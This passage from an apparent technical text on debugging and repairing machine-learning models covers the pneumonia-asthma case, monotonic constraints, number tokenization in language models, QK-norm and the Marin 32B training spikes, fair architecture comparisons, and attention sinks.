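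Average accuracy on the web pages improved after just under 11 minutes of human work per final classifier. It improved more when the software chose posts that covered many of the important words than when it chose posts at random, and people deleted more words (200 on average, compared with 157). They largely agreed on which words to delete, as 174 of the 200 were each deleted by at least half of the people. The later rounds probably helped because retraining brought substitutes for the deleted words, such as names, into the explanations, where the next person could delete them.

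### Asthma in the pneumonia model

People can see without special training that "Posting" has nothing to do with religion. But asthma is clearly related to pneumonia, so a model that uses it looks reasonable until someone checks the direction of the effect.

In the mid-1990s, a large research project compared ways of predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate, but another model, made of readable rules, had learned that a history of asthma lowers the risk of death. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, an AAAS conference abstract, reports that the project's doctors thought this was probably a true pattern in the data. Patients with asthma usually went straight to intensive care, which was effective enough to bring their risk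 below average. The researchers chose logistic regression over the neural networks, which had presumably learned the same rule and might have learned others that nobody could see.

Two decades later, Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, returned to these data with a generalised additive model, which adds up a separate curve for each feature:

log-odds of death = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …

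Log-odds are another scale for probability, on which 0 means 50%. Their version also had ten terms for pairs of features. The data had 46 features for each of 14,199 patients, 10.86% of whom had died. The model's AUC was 0.857, against 0.843 for logistic regression. AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor. The new model also associated asthma with lower risk, but this time a doctor could see it on a graph.

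No test on the data would have revealed this as a fault, because the test patients with asthma had received the same intensive care, so the rule made the predictions more accurate. *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (Caruana, 2022), a set of lecture slides, describes the same model as good for health insurers, who want to predict what will happen to patients under normal care. It is dangerous for deciding whom to admit, because hospitals using it would send home people whose low risk depended on being in hospital. Only someone who knows how hospitals treat asthma and what the prediction is for can tell whether the rule is a fault.

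A surprising pattern in a model isn't reliable evidence of a fault either. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk, and Caruana and colleagues suspected the same cause. But among patients with cancer, the model predicted the highest risk for the youngest, and the researchers thought this reflected a real difference between childhood and adult cancers.

Deleting asthma and retraining may not remove the effect, because the patients with asthma would still be in the data with their unusually good outcomes, and the model could fit those outcomes through related features such as wheezing or chronic lung disease. Caruana and colleagues warn that removing a feature and retraining changes the graphs of the remaining features. Editing the learned term leaves the other graphs unchanged. The developer trains with asthma included, so that its own graph captures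 as much of the effect as possible, then sets that graph to zero or redraws it. Each graph averages zero over the training patients, so removing one does not shift the average log-odds.

Editing also has limits. If the model has attributed some of asthma's effect to chronic lung disease, setting the asthma term to zero leaves that part in place. Zero also means average risk, although doctors believe that untreated patients with asthma are at higher risk. The developer could raise the graph instead, but the data contain little evidence of how far to raise it. An ordinary neural network has no separate asthma term to edit.

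Wang, Kale and colleagues made these edits easier with GAM Changer, a tool that lets doctors reshape the curves on screen (*Interpretability, Then What?*, 2022). They used it to remove the asthma effect and to raise the predicted risk for patients over 100, which the model had put far below that of slightly younger people. Raising the risk lowered overall accuracy by 0.0004 and added two false alarms among the 28 patients affected.

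Deciding what to edit remains difficult. Wang and colleagues showed seven data scientists a loan model in which people with almost no debt seemed less likely to repay than people with a little. Five thought this made sense, because people with no debt may have little experience of loans. Two of those five changed it anyway, one because they did not want the model to penalize people for having no debt. Another participant thought it was more objective to retrain the model until it learned the expected pattern.

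Language models can now do some of the reading. In *Data Science with LLMs and Interpretable Models* (2024), GPT-4 examined a version of the pneumonia model and reported that predicted risk fell at very high creatinine levels, although high creatinine usually means worse health. The pneumonia case is famous, so it may have been in GPT-4's training data. A fairer test would use flaws that cannot have been in the training data. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026) has a suitable design, with planted flaws that include effects in a medically wrong direction. The language model is prompted to find problems without being told that any were planted, and it must state each one in a form that a program can check.

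### Constraining the direction of an effect

If experts know which way an effect should go, the developer can build that into training. Abbas, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Fixing a Model That Learned Worse Cancer Means Lower Risk*, did this for a model that predicts whether bladder cancer will return. Their data came from 435 patients in a British trial, 153 of whom had a recurrence. The model was XGBoost, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees.

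Abbas and colleagues first tested the trained model by changing one feature at a time to its next-worse value for each patient, keeping the others fixed, and checking whether the predicted risk fell. It fell in 74.3% of cases for tumour stage and 90.2% for carcinoma in situ, a flat but aggressive form of the cancer. The model had learned this pattern from the data, where the cancer came back in 45.1% of patients at the earliest stage and 28.4% at the next. They think that patients with worse disease received stronger treatment, but the trial had no measure of treatment that would let them test this directly.

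The usual checks did not reveal the problem. The model's AUC was ordinary, and so was its plot from SHAP, a widely used feature-attribution method, because the plot ranked features by the size of their contributions. Checking the sign of the contributions from tumour stage would have revealed the problem, because the correlation between tumour stage and its SHAP value was −0.85.

The repair was a monotonic constraint on seven features, which allows predicted risk to rise or stay level as a feature gets worse, but not fall. The direction for each feature came from European clinical guidelines. AUC went from 0.718 to 0.723, a difference well within chance. The share of wrong-way responses fell to zero, but the constraint guarantees this, so it isn't evidence that the repair succeeded.

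The constrained model almost stopped using tumour stage, which dropped to 17th of 18 features in importance. Abbas and colleagues consider this safer than a reversed effect, which seems right. But the model reached the same accuracy mainly through its eleven unconstrained features, and some of those could reproduce the reversed effect. The researchers had removed composite scores that include stage for this reason, but they kept a feature for whether the patient had received a first course of treatment, which could still act as a substitute for stage. A test that changes stage and holds everything else fixed cannot detect this substitution. Trying to predict stage from the eleven unconstrained features would show how much information about stage they contain.

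A constraint is also harmful if the true effect changes direction. In a sepsis model that Wang and colleagues edited, both low and high body temperatures were dangerous. Requiring risk to always rise with temperature would have hidden the danger of low temperatures, so they required it only over the range where doctors expected risk to rise.

### Adding a missing feature

*The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) proposes repairing the pneumonia model differently, by adding a feature that records whether a lung specialist has seen the patient recently. Retraining with this feature would probably show that asthma by itself raises the risk. This depends on having enough patients with asthma who had not recently seen a specialist. If nearly all of them had, the model could not separate the effect of asthma from the effect of specialist care.

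Admission to intensive care would explain the low risk more directly, but the model has to make its prediction before anyone is admitted. A feature that seems useful can also leak the outcome because of when it is measured. Abbas and colleagues left out the number of treatment doses each patient received, because treatment stops early when the cancer returns, so a low count partly reveals the outcome.

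A good new feature may also appear useless because it was prepared incorrectly. Mindful Modeler describes adding weather features to a model that forecasts river flow at 26 sites. Overall performance dropped a little, which could have been a reason to discard them. But forecasts made on the latest date, when the model should have the most information, became much worse. The developer shuffled each weather feature among the examples for that date, and the error did not change, so the features were not contributing to those forecasts. The preparation code had left their values blank, and the software accepts blanks without reporting a problem.

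### Encoding the same information differently

The pneumonia data listed a heart rate of 0 for 91% of patients. The people who prepared the data used 0 when a patient's heart rate was normal or unmeasured, and no patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120. A model with a flexible curve can treat 0 as a special case, but a linear model would treat it as a heart rate even lower than a dangerously slow one. A separate yes-or-no feature for "normal or not measured" would remove the confusion.

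Expert encodings can also discard detail. For the 1990s study, doctors had divided age and other measurements into clinically meaningful ranges. When Caruana and colleagues trained their additive model on those ranges instead of the original numbers, its AUC fell by about 0.01.

The way language models encode numbers has long caused errors. Before a model processes text, a program called a tokenizer splits it into tokens. A common method, byte-pair encoding, merges characters that often occur together, which suits words better than numbers. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example in which 12345 becomes a single token but 12346 is split into 123 and 46.

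Many newer tokenizers instead split digits into groups of three from the left, so 1234567 becomes 123, 456 and 7, and 89123 becomes 891 and 23. The first group counts tens of thousands in one number and hundreds in the other, so the model must work out how the groups line up before it can add them. Grouping from the right gives 1, 234, 567 and 89, 123, whose last groups have the same place value. A user can force this grouping by writing commas, and *A Triadic Suffix Tokenization Scheme for Numerical Reasoning* (2026) cites improvements of up to 20% in whole-number arithmetic. Because adding commas changes only the input, it is an easy way to test whether tokenization is the cause.

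Giving each digit its own token avoids uneven groups, and it consistently improved arithmetic in controlled experiments cited in *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026). The Qwen models do this, while newer Llama models and OpenAI's open models have tokens for every number of up to three digits. But the model still has to determine each digit's position. *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings* (2024) reports that transformers, the architecture behind most language models, had more trouble with this than with the addition itself, even with several million training examples.

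The paper's solution, Abacus embeddings, adds a signal to each digit for its position within its number. If numbers are written with the units first, digits with the same signal have the same place value. Models trained this way on numbers of up to 20 digits could add longer numbers, and did so better than models using earlier position encodings. A single training run is weak evidence in this area, because in earlier work that the paper cites, changing only the random seeds reduced accuracy from near perfect on 100-digit sums to 0% on 90-digit ones.

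In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) tested commercial models from 2025 on sums of two numbers with 1 to 100 digits, asking for the answer alone. Accuracy fell well below 100% for every model working without code. Most errors were either misalignments, where the model shifted one number sideways before adding, or close carries, where it carried a 1 when a column added up to 9 or failed to when the column came to 10. These two kinds accounted for 87.9% of errors for Claude Opus 4.1, 62.9% for GPT-5 and 92.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

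Tokenization seems to explain many of the misalignments. GPT-5 groups digits in threes from the left, and it was significantly more accurate when the length was a multiple of three. Claude Opus 4.1 most often shifted a number by three digits, and the Gemini models by one. The carry errors looked like independent random errors. If a model gets each close carry wrong with probability p, it gets a sum with n of them right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Adding two random 50-digit numbers involves about ten close carries, so even p = 2% would make nearly one sum in five wrong. Better digit alignment would probably not fix the carry errors.

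Results are better for shorter numbers. Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings*, tested eight leading models on numbers with at most 15 significant digits and found that the models were excellent at addition. They were poor at multiplication and division unless they reasoned at length, sometimes using 5,000 to 30,000 tokens on a single calculation.

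BitTokens encodes an entire number in one token and was designed to avoid the weaknesses of two earlier attempts. The first, xVal, multiplies a learned vector by the number's value, but it works only over a narrow range and loses exact digits. The second, FoNE, represents a number as a set of angles. Models can easily learn to add numbers by adding their angles, but multiplication has no such simple rule. BitTokens instead uses the binary format in which computers store decimals, with separate bits for the sign, the scale and the digits. With this encoding, even small language models learned basic arithmetic almost perfectly.

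Changing the encoding of a large model means training it again. For occasional sums, it is easier to let the model run code. The version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could do so usually wrote a short program for the addition, and made errors only when it skipped the program or copied the answer wrongly. Kreitner and colleagues regard such tools as a crutch. Their objection is strongest for models that must read tables with many thousands of numbers, where calling a program for every step is slow and each number takes several tokens.

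### Features from explanations and from language models

Lomuscio, Bajardi and colleagues (2023), in *Streamlining models with explanations in the learning loop*, tried to build new features automatically from a model's explanations. They trained a small neural network on each of four tables of data, calculated SHAP scores for every example, and used the scores in two ways. One method multiplies each value by the size of its SHAP score, which shrinks unimportant values towards zero, and trains a new network on the result. This process can be repeated. The other method keeps only the K most important values in each example, with K between 3 and 20, and replaces the rest with neutral ones.

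Both methods made the explanations shorter, but neither clearly improved accuracy. Repeated multiplication reduced accuracy slightly on the cancer and kidney data and more on the heart-risk and student data. Keeping the top K values noticeably reduced accuracy only on the student data. Ordinary feature selection, which keeps the same few features for every example, did about as well.

Both methods simplify a model more than they repair it. SHAP scores show what the first network relied on, so if it relied on a shortcut, both methods would preserve the shortcut and remove evidence that might compete with it. The new network also needs the old one to calculate scores for each new case. To repair the model, a person would have to remove the bad features between the two training runs, as the Mechanical Turk workers did.

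Language models can propose features using outside knowledge that a SHAP score doesn't contain. *FeatEHR-LLM* (2026) describes a system for health records in which a language model writes several short programs for each variable or clinical question. The features often differ only in a threshold or in how they summarise repeated measurements. The paper argues that these near-duplicates can help decision-tree models by offering alternative places to split the data. It also warns that readable code can contain a plausible but clinically wrong definition.

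A wrongly defined feature can still raise the test score, for the same reason that the test score did not reveal the asthma rule. The developer should also compare the model with and without the proposed features on fresh data, as when testing many internal features. Near-duplicate features also make later repairs harder. If a doctor finds that one version of a feature is a shortcut, deleting it will achieve little while several others correlated with it at 0.9 remain, so the developer has to remove or edit the whole group.

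## Changing the network architecture

A network can fail even when its inputs contain everything the task needs. A layer may discard a detail, the network may never combine two inputs that belong together, or its internal values may grow until training breaks down. Intervening on the trained network can often narrow down which part is responsible.

| Finding | Part of the network | Possible change | Other causes to rule out |
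|---|---|---|---|
| Two inputs differ in one detail, and their activations differ before a layer but match after it | Pooling or stride | Shrink the grid later, or by less | The task may not need the detail |
| Swapping two inputs leaves the output the same when it should change | Position encoding | Add an encoding or replace it | Order may rarely have mattered in the training data |
| Changing a distant input barely affects an output that depends on it | Connections between positions | Add a connection, or a loss that rewards using the distant input | The connection may exist, but training may not have made use of it |
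| Attention scores keep growing and the loss jumps | The calculation of the scores | Normalise the values that go into them | The learning rate, the order of the data or a coding error |

### Detail lost in the first layers

*Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) is a well-known early case of an explanation leading to a new architecture. It examined the record-setting image classifier that Krizhevsky and colleagues had published the year before. The classifier had learned from ImageNet's 1.3 million labelled photographs in 1,000 classes.

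A convolutional layer slides small grids of weights, called filters, across the image and records how well each filter matches each place. The stride is the number of pixels the filter moves at each step. The first layer of Krizhevsky's network used filters of 11 by 11 pixels and a stride of 4. Zeiler and Fergus ran the layers in reverse from single activations to see which image pattern had produced each one. Many first-layer filters responded to very fine or very coarse patterns, with few in between. The second layer showed aliasing, which Zeiler and Fergus attributed to the large stride.

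Aliasing occurs when readings are too far apart for the pattern they sample. With a reading every 4 pixels, stripes that repeat every 5 pixels give the same readings as stripes that repeat every 20, so later layers can't distinguish them. With a reading every 2 pixels, the two patterns give different readings.

Zeiler and Fergus reduced the filters to 7 by 7 and the stride to 2. The correct label was missing from the new network's five best guesses for 16.5% of validation images, down from 18.1% for their copy of the original network. The second-layer patterns also became cleaner, which is good evidence that the stride had caused the aliasing.

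The drop in error is weaker evidence that the aliasing had caused the errors, because the filter size and the stride changed together. The new network also had full connections in three later layers where Krizhevsky's had only some, because his team had split the network across two graphics cards. Training took about 12 days, which may be why nobody tried each change separately. Halving the stride gives four times as many readings, each from 49 pixels instead of 121, so the new first layer needs about 1.6 times as many multiplications. Widening three middle layers, a change that needed no visualisation, reduced the error further to 16.0%.

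In *How Convolutional Neural Networks Deal with Aliasing* (2021), Ribeiro and Schön later tested whether training alone prevents aliasing. They found that an image classifier could in principle learn filters that prevent it, but that aliasing still occurred in the trained network's intermediate layers. So a developer who finds aliasing probably can't rely on longer training to remove it. The developer would still need a training run to find out whether removing it improves accuracy.

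### Inputs that the network does not combine

Attention compares tokens by their content, so a transformer usually needs a position encoding to make full use of their order. The Abacus embeddings in the previous section repaired a network by giving it each digit's place within its number. But a layer without position encoding isn't necessarily faulty. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes language models in which three of every four layers attend only to nearby tokens and use a position encoding, while the fourth attends to the whole text and has none. The largest model handled texts longer than those it had trained on, which the report credits to this arrangement together with a gate on the attention output.

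If the network locates its inputs but doesn't combine them, the cause is harder to identify. Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, trained small transformers to multiply two four-digit numbers and write the answer directly, starting with the units digit. A network with two layers and four attention heads (attention operations that run in parallel within a layer) got less than 1% of the products right, although about 81% of the digits were correct. A network with 12 layers and eight heads did no better.

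The small network did succeed with a different training method, implicit chain of thought. The first training examples include the written intermediate steps, and the trainers remove more of them at each stage until only the question and answer remain. The network trained this way got every test product right, so the two-layer architecture was capable of the task. This success also let the researchers compare a network that had learned multiplication with one that had not.

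Let a_i and b_j be the digits of the two numbers, counted from the units. For each digit c_k of the answer, long multiplication computes

s_k = sum of all a_i · b_j with i + j = k

t_k = s_k + r_(k−1)

c_k = the last digit of t_k, and r_k = t_k divided by 10, rounded down,

where r is the carry. For 34 × 12, t₀ is 4 × 2 = 8, t₁ is 4 × 1 + 3 × 2 = 10, and t₂ is 3 × 1 plus a carry of 1, which gives the digits 8, 0 and 4, or 408. With four-digit numbers, the fourth digit of the answer depends on 10 of the 16 products of digits.

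Bai and colleagues changed one input digit at a time and measured the effect on every digit of the answer. In the failed network, some of the input digits that should have influenced the middle of the answer did not. They also used a simple linear model to read t_k from the activations, which worked much better on the successful network. The successful network's first-layer heads each attended to a pair of digits and stored information about their product at an intermediate position. The second layer collected the stored products needed for the next digit. The failed network had quickly learned the first two digits of the answer and the last one, then the third, but never the four in the middle.

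This suggested telling the network what to keep track of. Bai and colleagues added a second term to the loss,

L = L_answer + λ · L_sum,

where L_sum measures how well two heads in the second layer predict t_k, and λ sets how much that counts. The two-layer network then reached 99% accuracy without seeing any written working.

The repair changed the training objective but not the layers. A developer who saw only the first result might well have added layers, which the 12-layer test shows would have been wasted effort. Much larger networks may do better, since Bai and colleagues cite earlier work in which a model with 2 billion weights reached 95%. The comparison with the successful network was decisive because it ruled out a lack of capacity. Most developers don't have a working version of their model to compare with.

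The result doesn't quite prove the diagnosis. A network that has computed t_k has almost finished the digit, so the extra loss may have helped mainly by splitting a hard problem into easier steps. An equally informative target that involved only nearby digits would have been a useful control. The researchers also acknowledge that this loss is specific to multiplication.

Wei (2026), in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, disputes the diagnosis, arguing that distant digits matter only because researchers write the two numbers in a line. He wrote the numbers in binary and arranged the products of their digits in a two-dimensional grid, where each step of long multiplication involves only neighbouring cells. A network with 321 weights learned the rule for one step from numbers of 2 to 6 bits. When applied repeatedly, the network multiplied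 every sampled pair correctly, up to 4,096 bits. Transformers given the same grid learned the single step perfectly but failed when repeating it on larger grids, even with added position encodings.

Wei's network had to learn only how to add and carry, because its input already contains every product of two digits and its training examples show the correct result of each step. It also handles only binary numbers. The same finding, that a network fails to combine distant inputs, can lead one researcher to a new loss and another, like Wei, to a new input encoding and architecture. The loss takes less work to add to an existing transformer, but there is much better evidence for Wei's approach when the numbers in use will be longer than those in training.

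### Attention scores that keep growing

Sometimes the fault shows up during training, as sudden jumps in the loss. One known cause lies in how attention calculates its proportions. Each token produces a query, a key and a value, which are lists of numbers. The score between token i and token j is

score = (q_i · k_j) / √d = |q_i| |k_j| cos θ / √d,

where d is the number of entries in each list, |q_i| and |k_j| are the lengths of the query and key as vectors, and θ is the angle between them. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the output is the weighted average of the values.

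This formula doesn't limit the lengths of the queries and keys. *QUEST* (2026) describes how growth in one can cause growth in the other. If a token's information helps lower the loss, training lengthens its key and the queries that attend to it, and a long key can make related queries grow further.

Large attention scores make softmax give nearly all the weight to one token. If two tokens have scores of 2 and 1, their weights are 0.73 and 0.27. If both scores grow tenfold, the first weight becomes 0.99995. A small change in the scores changes the weights in proportion to p(1 − p), where p is either weight, and this factor falls from about 0.2 to 0.00005. The layer therefore almost stops learning which tokens to attend to, and training can become unstable.

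Query-key normalisation, or QK-norm, removes the lengths from the calculation. In its common form, it replaces each query by

q̂ = g · q / RMS(q), with RMS(q) = √((q₁² + … + q_d²) / d),

and does the same to each key before calculating the score. Here g is a list of learned gains, one for each entry. If all the gains are 1, the score is √d · cos θ, so with d = 128 it can't go above 11.3 however large the original queries and keys become.

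*Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities* (2023) gives fairly direct evidence that normalisation works. The researchers reproduced the growth of attention scores in small models by raising the learning rate. The loss diverged without normalisation, but adding it let them train a 1.2-billion-weight model at a learning rate of 0.3, hundreds of times the usual value for that size.

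Later work found that the details of the normalisation matter. The gains are learned, so they can still grow. In *QK-Normed MLA* (2026), the largest score rose slowly and then levelled off, which is harmless. *NVIDIA Kumo Tabular* (2026), a model for tables of data, at first had a further learned scale for the queries. These scales and the gains kept growing together while the loss looked almost normal, so the developers removed both.

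*NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* (2026) traces a similar problem to normalising all the heads of a layer together. This fixes only their combined size, so one head can still grow while others shrink. The growth appeared with Muon, a newer optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes). Normalising each head separately, with all other settings unchanged, suppressed the growth. The model already had QK-norm, so a developer who checked only for its presence would have looked for the cause elsewhere.

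QK-norm also discards the information carried by the lengths of queries and keys. A query's length controls how sharply a token focuses its attention, and a key's length controls how much attention a token attracts in general. Tao, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models without QK-Normalization*, tested whether models use this information by swapping key lengths between texts in trained models with 190 million weights. The loss rose by 0.188 in the standard model and by 0.00012 in the model with QK-norm.

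Yet losing this information seems to do little harm. Tao and colleagues trained models with and without QK-norm from scratch at five sizes. At 190 million weights, the models with QK-norm had a clearly lower loss. At 7 billion, the validation loss was 2.90 with QK-norm and 2.89 without it, while their own alternative, which encodes length as a pattern of waves, reached 2.86. The models with QK-norm presumably learned to convey the same information in other ways.

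### The Marin 32B run

The best-documented case of adding QK-norm to a model midway through training is Marin's 32-billion-weight language model, which Marin trained in public during the summer of 2025. Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025) says that by June the team had one full-time research engineer and a few doctoral students who gave advice. The team started with the design of Meta's Llama 3 models, which doesn't include QK-norm.

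The loss spiked more often than in Marin's earlier model with 8 billion weights, but it recovered quickly each time. The team noticed that large gradients usually came just before a spike. The gradient is the list of numbers that shows how the loss responds to each weight, and its norm is its overall size. The training code already scaled down any gradient with a norm above 1.0. Typical norms were about 0.2, so the team lowered the limit to 0.2 at around step 56,400, but the spikes continued.

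Unusually large updates (changes to the weights) appeared even earlier than the large gradients. At around step 72,200, the team began clipping any update more than two standard deviations above the recent average. They also tried skipping those steps. These measures may have made the spikes milder but did not stop them. The team then accidentally left update clipping off from about step 74,000 to step 80,000.

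Near step 80,000, after 2.679 trillion tokens, the loss spiked and did not return to its old level. The Marin team went back to the weights saved at that step and tried to continue without changing the architecture. First, they rebuilt the optimizer's stored history from the last good checkpoint so that clipping would use sensible averages. Training was stable for a few thousand steps before the spikes returned. They then switched the optimizer from AdamW to Muon, which looked promising at first, but the loss began to climb.

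The team then added QK-norm and warm-started from the same weights, keeping the optimizer's state and raising the learning rate gradually over 1,000 steps. The loss jumped at first, as one would expect, since the attention layers had learned to work with the lengths of the query and key vectors, which the normalisation now removed. According to Marin's retrospective, the loss recovered within about 10 billion tokens. The spikes did not come back in the next 80,000 steps (2.684 trillion tokens).

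The speed of the recovery is less impressive because the learning rate was still well below its peak, and loss often falls temporarily when the learning rate is low. Each step used about 33.5 million tokens, so 10 billion tokens is only about 300 steps. In an earlier post, Marin reported that the catch-up took 6.5 billion tokens and that the loss overshot because of the warm-up before settling slightly below its old course. The two figures may reflect different definitions of recovery.

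The long stretch without spikes is much stronger evidence. A warm-up of 1,000 steps could calm training for a while, but it is hard to see how it would prevent spikes for 80,000 steps. The failed restarts also help, because they show that restarting from step 80,000 was not enough. But they are only partial controls, because each differed from the successful restart in more than QK-norm, and the Muon run also changed the optimizer. Marin's accounts report gradients, updates and losses rather than attention scores, so they don't show directly that growing scores caused the spikes.

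The missing control is a restart from step 80,000 with the same optimizer state and warm-up, but no QK-norm. The rebuilt run had relapsed within a few thousand steps, so 5,000 steps would probably have been enough. That is about 168 billion tokens, or 2.6% of the 6.4 trillion used to train the final model. Skipping the control was understandable for a team of one engineer with a failing run. QK-norm very probably stopped the spikes, given the results of the full run and the small-scale experiments, which converged with normalisation and diverged without it.

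The Marin team knew about QK-norm from the start but left it out because the model with 8 billion weights had been stable without it, as had trials with 22 and 70 billion. Trials can miss an instability that appears late in a long run. Meta also seems to have trained much larger Llama models without QK-norm, so better settings might have kept the original design stable. The team later called its decision hubris and wrote that it should have tested QK-norm earlier.

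A later incident in the same run shows that a jump in the loss doesn't prove that the architecture is at fault. Near step 190,000 the training loss shifted and stayed at its new level, while the validation loss didn't change. The cause was poor shuffling, which had put similar examples close together. The team restarted from step 160,000 with a better shuffle and cleaner mathematics data, and the shift disappeared.

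### Comparing architectures fairly

QK-norm is unusual because it has helped so many teams. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Fedus, Narang and colleagues (2021) rebuilt more than 40 published transformer variants in one codebase and found that most did not meaningfully improve performance over a baseline with 223 million weights. The changes that helped were mostly small, such as a different activation function, or made the model larger or slower. Others had originated in the same codebase.

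Mistakes in the rebuilding could explain such a result, so the researchers asked the inventors of 12 techniques to review the code. Six replied, and all confirmed it was correct.

Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, repeated the exercise with 19 newer changes, using models with 1.2 billion weights and scoring them on 12 language tasks. They trained the baseline three times with different seeds, and its average scores ranged from 48.15% to 48.53%. Six changes scored better than the variation between seeds would explain, six scored worse, and seven made no clear difference. After a correction for testing 19 changes at once, only two improvements remained. One of those, HybridNorm, failed to train at 3 billion weights with any of three seeds.

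Even two improvements may be too many, because three runs give only a rough estimate of the noise. The stronger one, a variant of softmax called Softpick, also had three runs. Comparing them with the baseline runs gives p = 0.0053, which becomes about 0.10 after the correction (multiplying by 19). QK-norm gained half a percentage point at 1.2 billion weights, which was not significant after the correction, and 1.4 points at 3 billion. Zhao and colleagues managed to train seven promising changes at the larger size, and all seven beat the baseline, but all were compared with the same single baseline run. If that run scored low by chance, all seven would look better than they are.

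A change to attention can also damage a model's abilities while barely raising its loss. Replacing softmax with a function that scores each token separately left the validation loss only 2.4% above the baseline but lowered the task average by 16 points. A developer revising attention should therefore test the abilities the model needs as well as measure its loss.

A fair comparison also requires both networks to have the same resources. Equal numbers of weights don't guarantee equal computation, because a network can use the same weights several times. The Universal Transformer, one of the variants that Fedus and colleagues tested, applies one block repeatedly. It had 84 million weights, far fewer than the baseline, but needed about four times as many operations. Operation counts can also mislead, so measuring training speed is useful. When a change adds weights, the developer can remove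 some elsewhere, as Tao and colleagues did by slightly narrowing other layers of their models.

Researchers disagree about whether to tune the settings for each design. Fedus and colleagues kept them fixed, arguing that a useful change should work without special tuning. As a check, they tried 25 configurations of the Universal Transformer. Only two improved on its first result, and the best reached a loss of 2.265, still worse than the baseline's 2.182. Zhao and colleagues also used one recipe for every method, arguing that tuning each one would bring back the differences they were trying to remove.

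A learning rate that suits the old design may not suit the new one. In *Explicit Multi-head Attention for Inter-head Interaction in Large Language Models* (2026), the proposed form of attention trained stably at learning rates up to 0.003, while other forms became unstable above 0.001. Each design did best near its highest stable rate. Comparing them all at 0.001 would have missed part of the new design's benefit, and comparing them at 0.003 would have made the others look much worse than they are. The researchers chose the rates from short runs that used a small fraction of the full training budget.

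To repair a particular model, it is better to tune each design than to use a fixed training recipe, provided that both designs get the same number of runs. Trying the revised network at ten learning rates gives it ten chances of a lucky result, so comparing its best run with a single run of the old network would exaggerate the improvement. A fixed recipe is better for surveys of which changes other people can adopt easily.

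The remaining rule is to change one thing at a time, which Zeiler and Fergus did not do. Sirovatka and colleagues report that all three Trinity models completed training without a loss spike, but the design also combined several changes (QK-norm, gated attention and extra normalisation around each layer), so the result is weak evidence for the effect of any one of them.

Cerruti, Rieder and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Attention Architectures*, tested two changes one at a time. They wanted to pass information between the memories of successive layers in networks that keep a running summary of the text. Their first version sent each layer's correction to its memory into the next layer's memory, and it did not beat the baseline. They then sent the correction into the main stream of activations instead, which also gave no improvement. Sending the stored value itself into that stream gave a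 modest improvement. If they had made both changes at once, they would not have known that the choice of signal mattered.

Keeping everything else equal can even mean leaving a known fault in place. *NCP-ArchPreview* normalised whole layers in its main experiments to match the OLMo 3 model it was compared against, even though its developers had found that normalising each head separately controlled the attention scores better.

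## A worked case: attention sinks in transformers

QK-norm limits how large attention scores can grow, but a head can still give nearly all of its attention to one token. When many tokens attend mostly to the same one, researchers call that token an *attention sink*. On an attention map, where rows are the attending tokens and columns are the tokens they can attend to, a sink appears as a bright vertical stripe. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 200 studies of the pattern and describes sinks as uninformative tokens, typically the first token of a text or a patch of plain background in an image.

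The stripe looks like a fault. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that in a language model with 15 billion weights, the first token received 46.7% of all attention on average, and 83% in one layer. Since 2023, several teams have changed their architectures to remove sinks, and some then measured both the sinks and the models' performance.

### Why attention has to go somewhere

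For each token i, an attention head computes

o_i = A_i1 · v_1 + … + A_in · v_n, with A_ij = exp(s_ij) / (exp(s_i1) + … + exp(s_in)),

where s_ij is the score between tokens i and j, and v_j is the value of token j. The network then adds o_i to the activations of token i. The softmax weights A_ij always add up to 1. Lowering all the scores by the same amount changes nothing, because the change cancels out in the fraction. If a head scores each of 100 tokens at −20, each still gets 1% of the attention.

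A head that looks for, say, an opening bracket has nothing useful to add when the text contains none. It can't set its weights to zero, so it can add nothing only if the values cancel each other out or if nearly all the weight goes to a token whose value is close to zero. Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, show how small that value has to be. If a sink receives at least 1 − ε of the attention and the head's output is no longer than δ, then

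|v_s| ≤ (δ + ε · V_max) / (1 − ε),

where V_max is the length of the longest value. With 99% of the attention on the sink, a longest value of 10 and an output no longer than 0.1, the sink's value can't be longer than about 0.2.

*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) proves that softmax models need a sink for some tasks. In the task it studies, the model must act when a trigger token appears and otherwise do nothing. Any one-layer softmax model whose error approaches zero must give nearly all its attention to a fixed token wherever there is no trigger. A model whose attention weights don't have to add up to 1 can solve the task without a sink. *Abstention and Noise Filtering* (2026) describes a smaller change, which Miller proposed in 2023, that adds 1 to the softmax denominator. With 100 scores of −20, the weights would then add up to almost zero.

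Changing the training objective can also remove most of a sink. Rizwan, Salam and Uddin (2026) found this in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, using very small models of about a million weights. Models trained to predict every token gave the first token 31.6% of their attention on average. Models with the same architecture gave it 4.9% when trained to predict only the final answer. The results varied a lot between seeds, but the lowest of the three runs with full prediction (8.9%) was still above the highest of the three answer-only runs (5.1%).

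### Registers for image networks

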